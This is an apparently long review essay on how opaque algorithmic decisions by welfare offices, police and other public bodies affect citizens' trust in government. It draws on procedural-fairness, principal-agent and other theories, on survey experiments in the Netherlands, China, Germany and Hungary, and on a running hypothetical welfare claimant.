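# Algorithmic opacity and trust in government: evidence across societies

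## What algorithmic opacity, institutional trust and legitimacy mean

Algorithmic opacity is the difficulty of finding out or understanding how a computer system reaches a decision. Welfare offices now rely on such systems to choose whom to investigate, police forces to choose whom to watch, and school authorities to choose who gets a place. Many writers expect citizens who cannot see the reasons for these decisions to trust the state less. Whether they do is hard to answer because "opaque", "trust" and "legitimate" each have several meanings.

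Ruth Haldane receives a housing allowance. She learns in a letter from the welfare office that a risk-scoring system has flagged her claim for possible fraud, and that the office has stopped her payments for six weeks while it investigates. The letter gives no reason. When she calls the helpline, the clerk can see her score, 81 out of 100, but doesn't know what went into it.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that an official makes by relying heavily on the system's output. Ruth's case fits this definition because the official who signed her letter did little more than accept the score. Ruth now believes that she cannot find out or understand how the office reached its decision. This belief is called perceived opacity. Actual opacity means the real obstacles to finding out or understanding, whether or not she has noticed them.

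### Where opacity comes from

Most writers on the subject sort those obstacles using a scheme that the researcher Jenna Burrell published in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, summarizes her three sources of opacity as intentional concealment (secrecy), technical illiteracy (lack of expertise) and cognitive mismatch (complexity).

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity to picture. The welfare office may have a list of risk factors and refuse to publish it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes a real example, New York City's school admissions lottery. A matching algorithm assigns children to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Officials do not disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system.

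Suppose instead that the office publishes its code. Ruth can't read code, so she is no better off, though a programmer could understand it. Opacity that comes from lack of expertise therefore depends partly on the reader. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Burrell, that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to the person who has to deal with it.

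Some systems are too complex for even their programmers to understand. If the office trained its system by machine learning, the system derived its rules from thousands of past cases and stores them as a large set of numerical weights. Burrell traces this kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematics in very many dimensions and "human-scale reasoning". The developers can inspect every weight and still be unable to explain why Ruth scored 81 and her neighbour 40. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) follows the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in calling this "natural" opacity, and contrasts such systems with decision trees, branching lists of yes-or-no questions that a patient reader can trace however long they grow.

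The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests addressing lack of expertise through better education and independent experts who can advise the people affected. It suggests addressing complexity with simpler models, though these may be less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful about building explanations into the system, which could help with both problems. Neither paper presents secrecy as easy to overcome, since the organisation that keeps the secret usually has an interest in keeping it.

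Scholars disagree about which obstacle matters most. Cofone and Strandburg think people overrate technical obstacles, because an agency can disclose much about even the most inscrutable model, including the nature of its training data, its main design choices and its error rates. They also think the usual excuses justify much less secrecy than agencies claim. Disclosure invites serious gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect proxies for what it is meant to measure, the disclosure concerns traits that people can change, they can change those traits with little effort or expense, and the change improves a person's score without improving their real eligibility. If Ruth's score depends on her age, for example, publishing that fact does not help fraudsters. The case for trade secrecy is weaker still where the government built the system itself or paid a contractor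 to build it to order, since the public has already paid for the invention.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that opacity is built into the mathematics of large models and would survive full disclosure, and that explanations generated after the fact are a fragile substitute. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Cofone and Strandburg are mostly concerned with whether the public can judge a system as a whole, by how often it accuses innocent people and whether it accuses some groups more than others. *Brokerage in the Black Box* is about why a given input produced a given output. An office could be entirely open about its error rates and still have no good explanation of why Ruth got an 81.

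Research on transparency describes this difference with the terms accessibility and explainability, which *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an experimental study, treats as the two core elements of algorithmic transparency. Accessibility means that a system's code, data or rules are open to outside scrutiny. Explainability means giving the person affected reasons they can understand. An agency can offer either without the other. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, points out that telling someone why an algorithm refused them benefits may reveal nothing about biased data or the influence of private vendors.

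### Seeming opaque and being opaque

Perceived opacity is only loosely related to actual opacity. Suppose the office's system consists of one simple rule that flags anyone whose declared rent changed twice in a year. The letter doesn't mention the rule, so the system still seems opaque to Ruth.

If a model with a million weights flags Ruth's claim, she might get a letter that reads, "We flagged your claim because your declared rent changed twice in a year." She may resent this, but she feels informed. She can't tell whether the sentence fairly summarizes how the model works or loosely describes one factor among hundreds. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two Dutch survey experiments in which every form of explanation raised trust. The participants were judging a mock version of a police system, so they were responding to the text they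 were shown.

Human officials can be opaque too, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes. If a caseworker had stopped Ruth's payments on a hunch and sent the same bare letter, she would know just as little about the reason. In a study, comparing an unexplained algorithm with an explained one therefore shows the effect of explanations, while comparing it with a human who gives no explanation shows how people view decisions made by machines.

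### Trust in what?

The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), which reports on surveys by this group of mostly rich democracies, defines trust as the belief that a person or institution will live up to one's expectations of good behaviour. Ruth could lose three kinds of trust. She may doubt the score and the system that produced it, and so lose decision trust, the belief that a particular decision, or the system behind it, is fair and competent. She may come to doubt the welfare office, and so lose agency trust, which is trust in the body that uses the system. Or she may think worse of the government or state as a whole, and so lose government trust.

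People do hold these opinions separately. The OECD asked adults in 33 member countries, mostly in late 2025, to rate their trust in public institutions from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). On average, 40% gave their national government 6 or more and 43% gave it 4 or less. The police, the courts and the armed forces scored highest, and local government and the civil service also scored higher than the national government. People's experiences of public services and everyday dealings with officials are much more strongly associated with trust in the civil service than with trust in the national government, which is associated with people's views of how it handles complex, long-term policy. Ruth's letter is an everyday dealing with officials, so if these associations are causal, which a survey cannot establish, it should reduce trust in the welfare office more than trust in the cabinet,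 at least until the system becomes a national scandal and therefore a question of policy.

Researchers do not always carefully distinguish trust from related concepts. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that the word "trust" appears on average more than 100 times per paper, though only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about trust. They separate trust from perception (how people interpret AI's role), attitude (whether they view it favourably) and acceptance (whether they are willing to use it). Someone might, for example, upload documents to a government office's automated portal without trusting it.

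Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is whether a person or institution deserves trust. *Trust in Government Redux*, a paper on political institutions, links trustworthiness to competence, impartiality and integrity. If nine in ten people Ruth's office accuses turn out to be innocent, the system fails on competence, and her loss of trust is warranted. A survey that recorded this loss would reflect people's correct judgment. A well-written letter that restored her trust in the same system would leave her worse informed. The OECD makes the related point that rising and falling trust gives institutions in democracies a reason to improve.

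### Legitimacy and regime type

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should obey it. Ruth can think the office is wrong about her and still send in her papers because she believes it has the right to ask for them. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority in fact has that right, whatever people believe. In Ruth's case, it might depend on whether a law authorised the scoring and whether she can appeal to someone able to overrule the office. Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, and a government that controls the news may have a lot of it while doing little to earn normative legitimacy.

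Comparing countries requires a measure of regime type, meaning whether a country is a democracy, an autocracy or a hybrid with elections that are not fully free or fair. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, among others, publish ratings. Academic studies often use Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1, and a companion measure sorts countries into four types, which *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sets out as follows.

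| Type | What defines it | Examples in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, Vietnam |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | India, Singapore |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with freedom of expression and association | Brazil, United States |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | Germany, Japan |

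Electoral autocracies are roughly what other writers call hybrids. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Countries also change category. The United States stopped being classified as a liberal democracy in 2025, so by this measure an American sample from 2020 and one from today come from different types of regime.

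High trust in a government does not indicate whether the country is a democracy. Mexico is one of only eight OECD countries where a majority expressed high or moderately high trust in the national government in 2025, yet V-Dem places it just on the autocratic side of the line between democracy and autocracy. Surveys in harsher regimes are also subject to preference falsification, in which people give a safe answer instead of their real opinion because they fear the consequences.

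### The chain from a letter to the state

The claim that opacity erodes trust in government needs four things to happen in order.

1. Ruth perceives the decision as opaque.
2. She judges it unfair.
3. She blames the agency.
4. She trusts the government less.

Any of the links can fail. A tidy explanation may keep her from perceiving any opacity. If the office clears her within a day, she may not mind the missing reasons, because people tend to judge decisions more kindly when they go their way, which researchers call outcome favourability. She may blame the software company or the clerk. Or she may lose trust in the welfare office but not in the rest of government. The next section covers theories of why each link should or should not hold, and later sections identify which links each study tests.

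A hypothetical example shows why an effect's place in the chain matters. Suppose 100 people get Ruth's letter and only half of those remaining go on to each next link. Fifty find the decision opaque, 25 think it unfair, about 12 blame the office and about six trust the government less. The last effect is an eighth the size of the first. Because the sample needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect's size, a study of trust in government would need roughly 64 times as many participants as a study of perceived opacity. A study that finds no effect on trust in government may therefore have been too small to detect one, even if the effect on perceived opacity is large.

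People's existing trust in government can also affect how they interpret opaque decisions. Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in AI systems. Someone who already distrusts the government may find Ruth's letter sinister, while her neighbour may see clumsy drafting.

### Three ways to study it

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions and compare their answers. Half the participants might read Ruth's letter as it stands, and half a version with a reason added, before both groups rate how fair the decision was. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference larger than chance would explain comes from the added reason. This is the best evidence of cause and effect, but the participants have lost no money, are reading about a stranger, and answer minutes later.

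A cross-national survey asks people in many countries the same questions about their actual governments, and it can compare democracies with autocracies. The OECD describes its own survey as valuable for showing how people receive and interpret what government does, so measuring how public systems actually perform requires other data. Such a survey can show that people who find the state opaque also trust it less, but it cannot easily show which came first or whether something else, such as a corrupt local office, caused both. The available research is also uneven. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% were surveys and 12.4% were survey experiments, but only 10.4% compared several countries. The United States accounted for 28.3% of the studies and China for 8.4%.

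A case study follows one deployed system and the people it affected, as researchers have done with the welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands. The stakes are real, and all four links may be visible in the same person. But there is no comparison case without the scandal, so if trust in government falls in the same years, a recession or an election may be the cause. Researchers also tend to pick systems that failed publicly, so they seldom study an opaque system that worked tolerably well for a decade without complaints.

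## Why opacity might lower trust, and why it might not

### Reasons and a hearing

If the welfare office correctly concludes that Ruth Haldane broke the rules, she may still feel that it treated her unfairly, because nobody told her the grounds for the accusation or asked for her side. Psychologists call this a judgement about procedural fairness, as opposed to the fairness of the result. The idea goes back to 1975, when, according to *What is procedural justice?*, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker hypothesised that people's satisfaction with how an authority settles their dispute depends partly on how fair they think the process was, whatever the ruling.

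Psychologist Tom Tyler's *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?* (2007) lists four things people look for in an authority: a chance to state their case, neutral decisions based on consistent rules, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority means well. An unexplained score interferes with most of them. Ruth can't answer an accusation whose grounds she doesn't know, and she can't tell whether the office scored her neighbours by the same rules. She may also take its silence to mean that it cares little whether it has the right person. So she resents the decision and trusts the office less. The theory implies that she could have accepted losing if she had received reasons and a hearing.

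Tyler's main evidence comes from interviews that he and Yuen Huo conducted with 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Tyler and Huo measured deference by combining whether people willingly accepted the decision, whether they were satisfied with it, and how they felt about the official. Among people who had been to court, the perceived fairness of the procedure and trust in the official together accounted for 79% of the variation in deference. Adding whether the decision was favourable and whether it was fair raised the figure only to 82%. For dealings with the police, the figures were 84% and 85%.

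These percentages probably exaggerate the importance of procedure. The trust questions included whether the official "is someone I trust", and the deference questions included how much people liked and respected the official, so anyone who had a good impression of the official would score high on both. The study also provides little evidence about opacity alone. One of the five questions about rule-based decision-making was whether people understood why the official had treated them that way, but Tyler's analysis combines the answers with those about neutrality and being heard.

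Procedural fairness theory implies that explainability matters more than accessibility for automated decisions. A short statement of the grounds for a decision, with the name of someone who can overturn it, would let Ruth judge the decision and reply. Full openness while officials are still designing the system could make their decisions worse, because people find it harder to change their minds or ask basic questions in front of an audience.

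One objection to reason-giving is that an office can make up respectable reasons after the fact. Defenders reply that officials who expect to justify themselves choose more defensible rules. This reply works better for the officials who set a system's goals than for the system itself, because a machine-learning model calculates Ruth's score the same way whether or not anyone later has to defend it.

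The theory therefore predicts that people who get a reason for a refusal will judge it fairer than people who don't, whether a human or a machine made the decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found this in experiments with 4,250 participants, where giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. That result concerns trust in the decision. For trust in government to fall as well, Ruth would have to see the office's conduct as typical of the state.

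### Losing control

The office has never accused Ruth's neighbour of anything, so she has no procedure to complain about. Principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation, explains why she might lose trust too. In the theory, a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it, and then has trouble checking what the agent does. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply this to a chain in which citizens delegate power to a government, and the government delegates part of it to an AI system.

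They identify three ways in which the second step can weaken control. The first is poor assessability, which is close to actual opacity. The second is dependency. If the office lets its experienced investigators go because the system does their work, it can't easily return to the old method when the system turns out to be flawed. The third is poor contestability. Ruth may have a formal right of appeal, but it does little to protect her if the panel is overworked or habitually defers to the computer.

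An AI system has no wish to slack off or enrich itself, so some of the usual worries about agents in the theory don't apply. It can still depart from what the government wants because of biased training data, mistakes in the model or badly defined goals. Wuttke and colleagues also draw on research into the "competence-control dilemma", in which principals want capable agents but find it hard to monitor or overrule agents much more capable than themselves. They expect what they call "failure by success", in which early systems save time and money and people like them, so the government uses them more widely, and trust falls as citizens become aware of how little anyone can check or undo.

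On this account, opacity can lower trust in government even if some links of the chain in the previous section are missing. A citizen who has never received an adverse decision may still conclude from the whole arrangement that elected officials are no longer in charge. The account also makes the distinctive prediction that learning how hard an AI system is to assess will lower trust in government even among people who have just read about the system's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues found this in a British survey experiment, which a later section examines.

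There are two reasons to doubt that opacity lowers trust. Citizens have never had much control over human bureaucracies, whose files and habits are also hard to inspect, so they may lose less control than the theory suggests. The three weaknesses also depend partly on what an office chooses to do. It can keep its investigators, fund a proper appeals panel and, if Cofone and Strandburg are right, disclose much more about its model.

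### Results first

Some people think this gives too much weight to process. On the performance view, people mostly care whether the system works for them. Ruth's neighbour gets her allowance two days after applying, concludes that the office is competent, and never wonders how it reached the decision. If the same office wrongly stops her payments next year, she will be angry about the money, and a good explanation would make her only slightly less angry.

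Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested this with 929 adults in Germany. Participants went through four invented scenarios in which an AI allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots or kindergarten places. They stated their preferences and got what they wanted in half of the scenarios. Some received no explanation of how the AI decided, some a short list of the factors it had considered, and others a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. Getting the preferred result was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system.

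The explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected a short explanation to help most when people lost, but they found strong evidence against this too. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. Values well below 1 favour the model without the effect, and every Bayes factor for explanations was below 0.02.

This experiment is limited evidence about trust in government. The AI did not belong to a government, and getting a disappointing garden plot in an invented scenario is far less serious than being accused of fraud. All participants had stated their preferences beforehand, which gave them a hearing of sorts. Each participant also experienced both wins and losses but only one level of explanation, which made differences in results much easier to notice than differences in explanation.

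Tyler's interviews are nevertheless compatible with the performance view, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 1 point, and each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance of the decision by 0.5. The better procedure then raises acceptance by 0.5. Suppose that a favourable result also raises perceived fairness by 1 point, because winners tend to think the process was fine, and raises acceptance directly by a further 0.75. The favourable result then raises acceptance by 1.25 in total. An interviewer would find, as Tyler did, that acceptance closely follows perceived fairness, yet improving the procedure would raise acceptance less than half as much as giving people the result they wanted.

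According to *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support*, a large earlier set of experiments suggested that acceptance of policy decisions depends much more on favourable outcomes than on fair procedures. But policies affect many people at once, and Ruth's case is more like the individual encounters that Tyler studied. The paper also treats political support separately from acceptance of a decision, since someone could resent a ruling and still support the system that produced it.

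The performance view predicts that an opaque system and an explained one will earn the same trust if their results are equally good. When trust collapses after a scandal over false accusations, supporters of this view would blame the accusations, not the secrecy. Opacity could still matter indirectly, because a secretive office can hide bad results for longer.

### Why more disclosure may not bring more trust

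Releasing more information may not raise trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observed that Britain had spent years making its institutions more open, yet reported trust seemed to have fallen. She noted that people trust friends and relatives without knowing everything about them. She concluded that deception damages trust, and that secrecy does harm only when it helps someone deceive.

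Transparency may do little to reduce deception, and O'Neill thinks it can even encourage it. People who know that the public will read what they write may "massage the truth", or say as little as possible. The result can be a flood of material that readers cannot sort. She thinks people need information that they can trace to a particular source and check. If Ruth's letter says that her declared rent changed twice in a year, she can look up her own rent agreements. But she could not check anything if the office posted its model's weights on a website, and she might even suspect that it uses a different model.

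O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. Trust and openness may have moved in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, or falling trust may have prompted the demands for openness. She also doubts that trust has fallen at all, pointing out that people tell pollsters they distrust the police but still call them when trouble threatens. If she is right, there may not have been a decline in trust that transparency failed to prevent.

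She adds a caution that applies directly to welfare systems. People's behaviour shows whom they trust when they have a choice, but it is poor evidence of either trust or distrust when they can't opt out. Ruth will keep claiming her allowance because she needs the money, so steady claim numbers would not show that claimants trust the office's software.

Disclosure can also lower trust because it reveals faults. An audit showing that the office mostly accuses innocent people would support its critics' complaints and turn some of its supporters against it. That fall in trust would be warranted, and a study would be wrong to count it as a failure of transparency. Even a reasonably well-run agency may disappoint people once they see the compromises and guesswork behind its decisions.

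The effect of disclosure should therefore depend on its content. Information that people can check and that reflects well on the system should raise trust. Unfavorable information should lower it, and material they can't understand should do little or add to suspicion. An experiment that compares "transparent" and "opaque" versions of a system without varying what people learn can't separate these possibilities.

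### Corrupt officials and hidden uses

Most of this reasoning assumes that the alternative to an algorithm is a fairly honest official, but outside Western democracies it may be a clerk who expects a bribe. Biały and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that data on how fair citizens think algorithms are came almost exclusively from Western democracies.

According to the substitution theory, people may trust an opaque algorithm more than the official it replaces. For example, a woman applies for a housing permit in a town where officials favour their relatives. She doesn't understand the software that now ranks the applications, but she never understood how the clerk ranked them either, and the software has no relatives to favour. She may therefore trust it more than the clerk, and give the government some credit for installing it. People generally consider AI more impartial than human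 decision-makers. They tend to prefer a human for allocating scarce resources, but that preference reverses when they are reminded of human bias. If the theory is right, the worse people think of their officials, the more they will favour automated decisions, even unexplained ones.

The weak point is that officials choose the software and may be able to override it. If applicants think the mayor's office adjusts the rankings, they will judge the software by the mayor's reputation. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) gives some support to this. In two experiments on authorities from outside people's own group, a fair procedure affected people's acceptance of decisions and their intention to protest only when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. So where people expect bias, explaining a refusal may not make them more likely to accept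 it.

Corruption is also an imperfect guide to regime type, since some democracies have corrupt officials and some autocracies run clean civil services. Corruption may also damage trust more in democracies, where people expect equal treatment and voters share some responsibility for the politicians they elect. A democratic government that replaced corrupt officials with software might then have more trust to regain than an autocratic one.

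The concealment theory concerns uses of a system that people don't know about. Suppose a government says its new scoring system catches fraudsters and rewards honest businesses, but also uses the scores to punish journalists and activists. Because the government controls the news, most citizens see only the benefits and approve, and their support falls when they find out about the punishments. Until then, actual opacity is high, but perceived opacity may be very low, since people have no reason to ask about a use they don't know about.

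In this case, unlike Ruth's, opacity helps maintain trust. The theory predicts that telling people about the repressive uses will lower their support, most of all among those who knew least beforehand. The prediction could fail if some citizens approve of the repression, or if others change their minds but hide it (preference falsification). Democratic governments also conceal things, including how their police forces use data, though a free press and independent courts make it harder to do so for long.

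The table compares each theory's prediction of how trust responds to an automated decision. Procedural fairness, principal-agent theory, the performance view and O'Neill's argument weren't designed to compare regimes, so their entries in the last column are extrapolations.

| Theory | Unexplained refusal | Explained refusal | Favourable decision | Democracy against autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
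| Procedural fairness | Trust falls | Trust falls less, or holds if the person also gets a hearing | Trust rises, but less if the process seems arbitrary | Bigger loss from opacity where people expect reasons and a hearing, more often in democracies |
| Principal-agent | Trust falls, and so does the sense of control | Smaller loss if the reason helps the person to appeal; dependency remains | Trust may rise at first while the sense of control falls | Bigger loss in democracies, where citizens expect to control the government |
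| Performance | Trust falls because the result is bad | Trust falls about as much | Trust rises, with or without reasons | No difference if results are equally good |
| Checkable information (O'Neill) | Suspicion, especially if the person has reason to fear deception | Trust holds if the person can check the reason | Little change from extra disclosure | Disclosure helps more where independent courts and journalists can verify it |
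| Substitution | Smaller loss than from a distrusted official's unexplained refusal | Reasons add little if people think officials control the machine | Trust rises, as people credit the machine with impartiality | Opacity costs less where people think officials are corrupt, whatever the regime |
| Concealment | Trust falls little if the refusal looks routine | A harmless-sounding reason protects trust; exposure of a repressive one destroys it | Trust rises while the repressive uses stay hidden | Opacity sustains support for longer in autocracies, and exposure then lowers it |

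## Experiments that explain a decision or withhold the reasons

Researchers in at least eight countries have run survey experiments on how people judge invented decisions, some much like the one in Ruth Haldane's letter. Almost all measure decision trust, so they test the first two links of the chain from a letter to the state, and only occasionally the third.

### A refused visa and a suspicion of fraud

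In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University asked whether people care more that outsiders can inspect an algorithm (accessibility) or that the person affected gets a reason (explainability). He wrote two scenarios for participants in the Netherlands and varied the two factors separately. In one scenario the authorities refuse a visa, and in the other they suspect someone of welfare fraud, as in Ruth's case. The scenarios differ in discretion, or how much room the decision leaves for judgement. A visa application mostly either meets the requirements or doesn't, whereas a suspicion of fraud depends on how someone weighs the signs.

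Explanations raised trust more than accessibility did, and trust rose in both the algorithm and the human decision-maker. This suggests that a better letter can improve people's opinion of an official who did not build the software, though it doesn't show that trust in the agency or the government would rise. The effects were not robust across the two scenarios, a visa refusal and a fraud accusation. These differ in discretion but also in other ways, such as who is involved and whether the state is withholding a favour or accusing someone of a crime, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

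Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations raised trust there too. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that accessibility also remained important and that transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. An online atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, with a "mixed" outcome.

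The Netherlands is a democracy and China a closed autocracy, but a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of regime type from other differences, such as people's experience with digital services or their opinion of experts. Grimmelikhuijsen also finished his study before ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject, while the Chinese participants probably answered after it. The theories in the previous section don't predict the difference between the results either. O'Neill's argument suggests that opening an algorithm to outsiders should help most where independent courts and journalists can look inside, and the Chinese result points the other way. Perhaps an authority that opens its system to inspection makes a stronger impression where authorities seldom do so, but this explanation was made up afterwards to fit the result.

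The difference may even be due to chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that accessibility raised trust by 0.10 points in the Netherlands and 0.20 points in China, and that each estimate had a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 0.08. The Chinese estimate would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant by the usual test, and the Dutch estimate would be 1.25, which is not. The researchers would report that accessibility matters in China but not in the Netherlands. Yet the gap between the estimates is only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. To show that the countries differ, researchers would have to give people in both the same questionnaire at the same time and test the gap itself.

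Preference falsification is less of a problem here than in an ordinary opinion poll. If every Chinese participant added a point to every answer out of caution, the extra points would cancel out when the researchers compared groups. If caution pushed answers near the top of the scale, explanations would have less room to raise them, so caution would be more likely to hide an effect than to create one. Caution could still bias the comparison if it varied with the scenario, for instance if participants hesitated more to criticise a system that the text describes as officially open.

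The replication is good evidence that giving reasons raises trust in decisions outside Western democracies. Extending procedural fairness theory to regimes suggests the effect should be smaller where people are less used to getting reasons and a hearing. Neither study could test that, and the Chinese results do not suggest that people there are indifferent to reasons.

### How much of a reason is enough

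Of the experiments discussed here, Henning and Langenbach's in Germany provides the fullest evidence on how detailed an office's reasons need to be. Their 4,250 participants came from an online panel and matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people waiting for a decision: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance for her three-year-old, and a student applying for a master's programme in psychology.

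Half of the participants read letters signed by an official. The other half read unsigned letters that opened with a statement that the decision was fully automated. Henning and Langenbach also wrote five versions of the reasons. In the daycare case, the barest letter told the mother only that the city could not offer her a place. The second, which the researchers called the placebo, added that the allocation followed the "applicable regulations", a phrase that explains nothing. The third gave the general rule, that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen daycare centres. The two fullest versions also applied the rule to her. One gave the cause, that the centres she had chosen had no free places. The other was counterfactual, meaning that it told her what would have changed the result: she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

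Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives the gains in this average over the letter without reasons, adjusted for age, gender, education and parenthood. The last column shows how much fairer participants rated the signed letter than the automated one.

| What the letter added | Gain, signed letter | Gain, automated letter | Remaining gap |
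|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason ("applicable regulations") | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

A gain of 1.22 is about a fifth of the scale, which has six steps from bottom to top. Reasons specific to the person's case raised ratings far more than the general rule did. They also raised ratings of the automated letters more than those of the signed ones, which closed most of what Henning and Langenbach call the human-automation fairness gap. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. In the daycare case, a smaller gap remained, at about a quarter of a point when the letter gave the cause and a little over a third when it gave the counterfactual.

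The estimates add up to a score about 0.64 points higher for an automated letter that stated the cause than for a signed letter that gave no reasons. This matters for Ruth because, if other people respond as the German participants did, a welfare office that keeps its software and explains each decision will seem fairer than one that goes back to caseworkers who explain nothing.

The placebo result is less reassuring, because the placebo gave participants no information about the decision, yet it produced about a quarter of the gain from a specific cause in automated letters and nearly half in signed ones. When an official signed the university's letter, the placebo did better than the general rule and as well as the reasons about the student's own case. Across the three cases, readers of automated letters rated the general rule as fairer than the placebo, while readers of signed letters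 saw no significant difference. So people are probably responding in part to the form of a reason, or to the politeness of offering one.

The ratings are also rather crude. Participants who thought the decision fair nearly always thought the treatment fair as well (correlation 0.88), so they may have been reporting one general impression. The version of the letter, the decision-maker and the participants' characteristics together accounted for only 7% to 12% of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement about fairness came from something the researchers did not include in these calculations.

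Biały and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and others in which more detailed explanations of automated decisions made them seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. Participants who knew more about AI were more willing to adopt the system, regardless of how detailed the explanation was.

### People judge machines partly for being machines

Henning and Langenbach varied both who decides and what reasons the person gets, whereas other studies vary only one of these. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, varied only the decision-maker in a survey of 2,100 people in Hungary, so their results are about attitudes to machines, not opacity. Participants read about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read that humans were involved, and the other that an AI-based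 system supported the decision. People trusted the human decisions more in every area except investment.

The preference for humans was weaker among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities. The researchers could not assign these traits at random, so they can't tell whether teaching people about AI would weaken the preference. People who already like technology may simply learn more about it.

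The Hungarian scenarios are of little use for comparing regimes because they were not about the state, although V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for several years. Distrusting an AI diagnosis does not show distrust of the government. The pattern is also much the same as in German studies. One of these, a 2020 experiment by Starke and Lünich that Biały and colleagues summarise, compared human and AI decision-makers in public administration. Participants thought AI less legitimate overall, more legitimate when it supported a human, and illegitimate whenever it decided alone.

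That last finding need not conflict with the finding that fully automated letters scored nearly as well as signed ones, because the two studies asked about different things. Henning and Langenbach asked whether a particular refusal was fair, while Starke and Lünich asked about perceived legitimacy, which concerns the right to decide. Ruth could find her own letter fair and still think that a computer has no right to stop anyone's rent money. If many people think this way, better letters will improve decision trust without making automation seem more legitimate.

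### Why this decision, and how the system decides

A government office can give two kinds of explanation. Rationale transparency means explaining why a particular decision was made, as in "We flagged your claim because your declared rent changed twice in a year." Process transparency means explaining how the system reaches decisions in general, as in "The system compares each claim with 40 indicators, and an officer reviews every score above 75." An office could provide either one without the other. For example, a claimant could read about all 40 indicators and still not know why her claim was flagged.

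The Dutch police use an algorithmic tool that assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and recommends whether the victim should file an official report. Esther Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues built a mock version for the experiments in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. According to the conference abstract *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), participants reported a fraud through the mock tool and all received the same recommendation. They then saw a randomly assigned explanation and decided whether to file a report. The study is more informative than most because it records this decision as well as participants' opinions.

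In the first experiment, the researchers tested a procedural explanation, a rationale, and the two combined on 717 people. Every kind raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. In the second, with 1,005 people, they tested a "directive" explanation, which gave specific instructions for getting the result the person wanted. Since every form of explanation helped, Nieuwenhuizen and her colleagues suggest that people may be responding to seeing a government make an effort.

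Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, which describes Nieuwenhuizen's research on the tool, reports that a reason for the specific decision had a substantial effect on trust, while information about how the algorithm reached its decision had only a small one. The two descriptions are compatible, because this one also reports some gain from explaining the algorithm. It agrees better with the German letters, in which a reason about the person's own case did more than a general rule. The difference affects what an office has to write. A paragraph about the algorithm is enough if the effort to explain is what raises trust, but if the reason matters, the office has to be able to say why it flagged Ruth, which is hard with a complex model.

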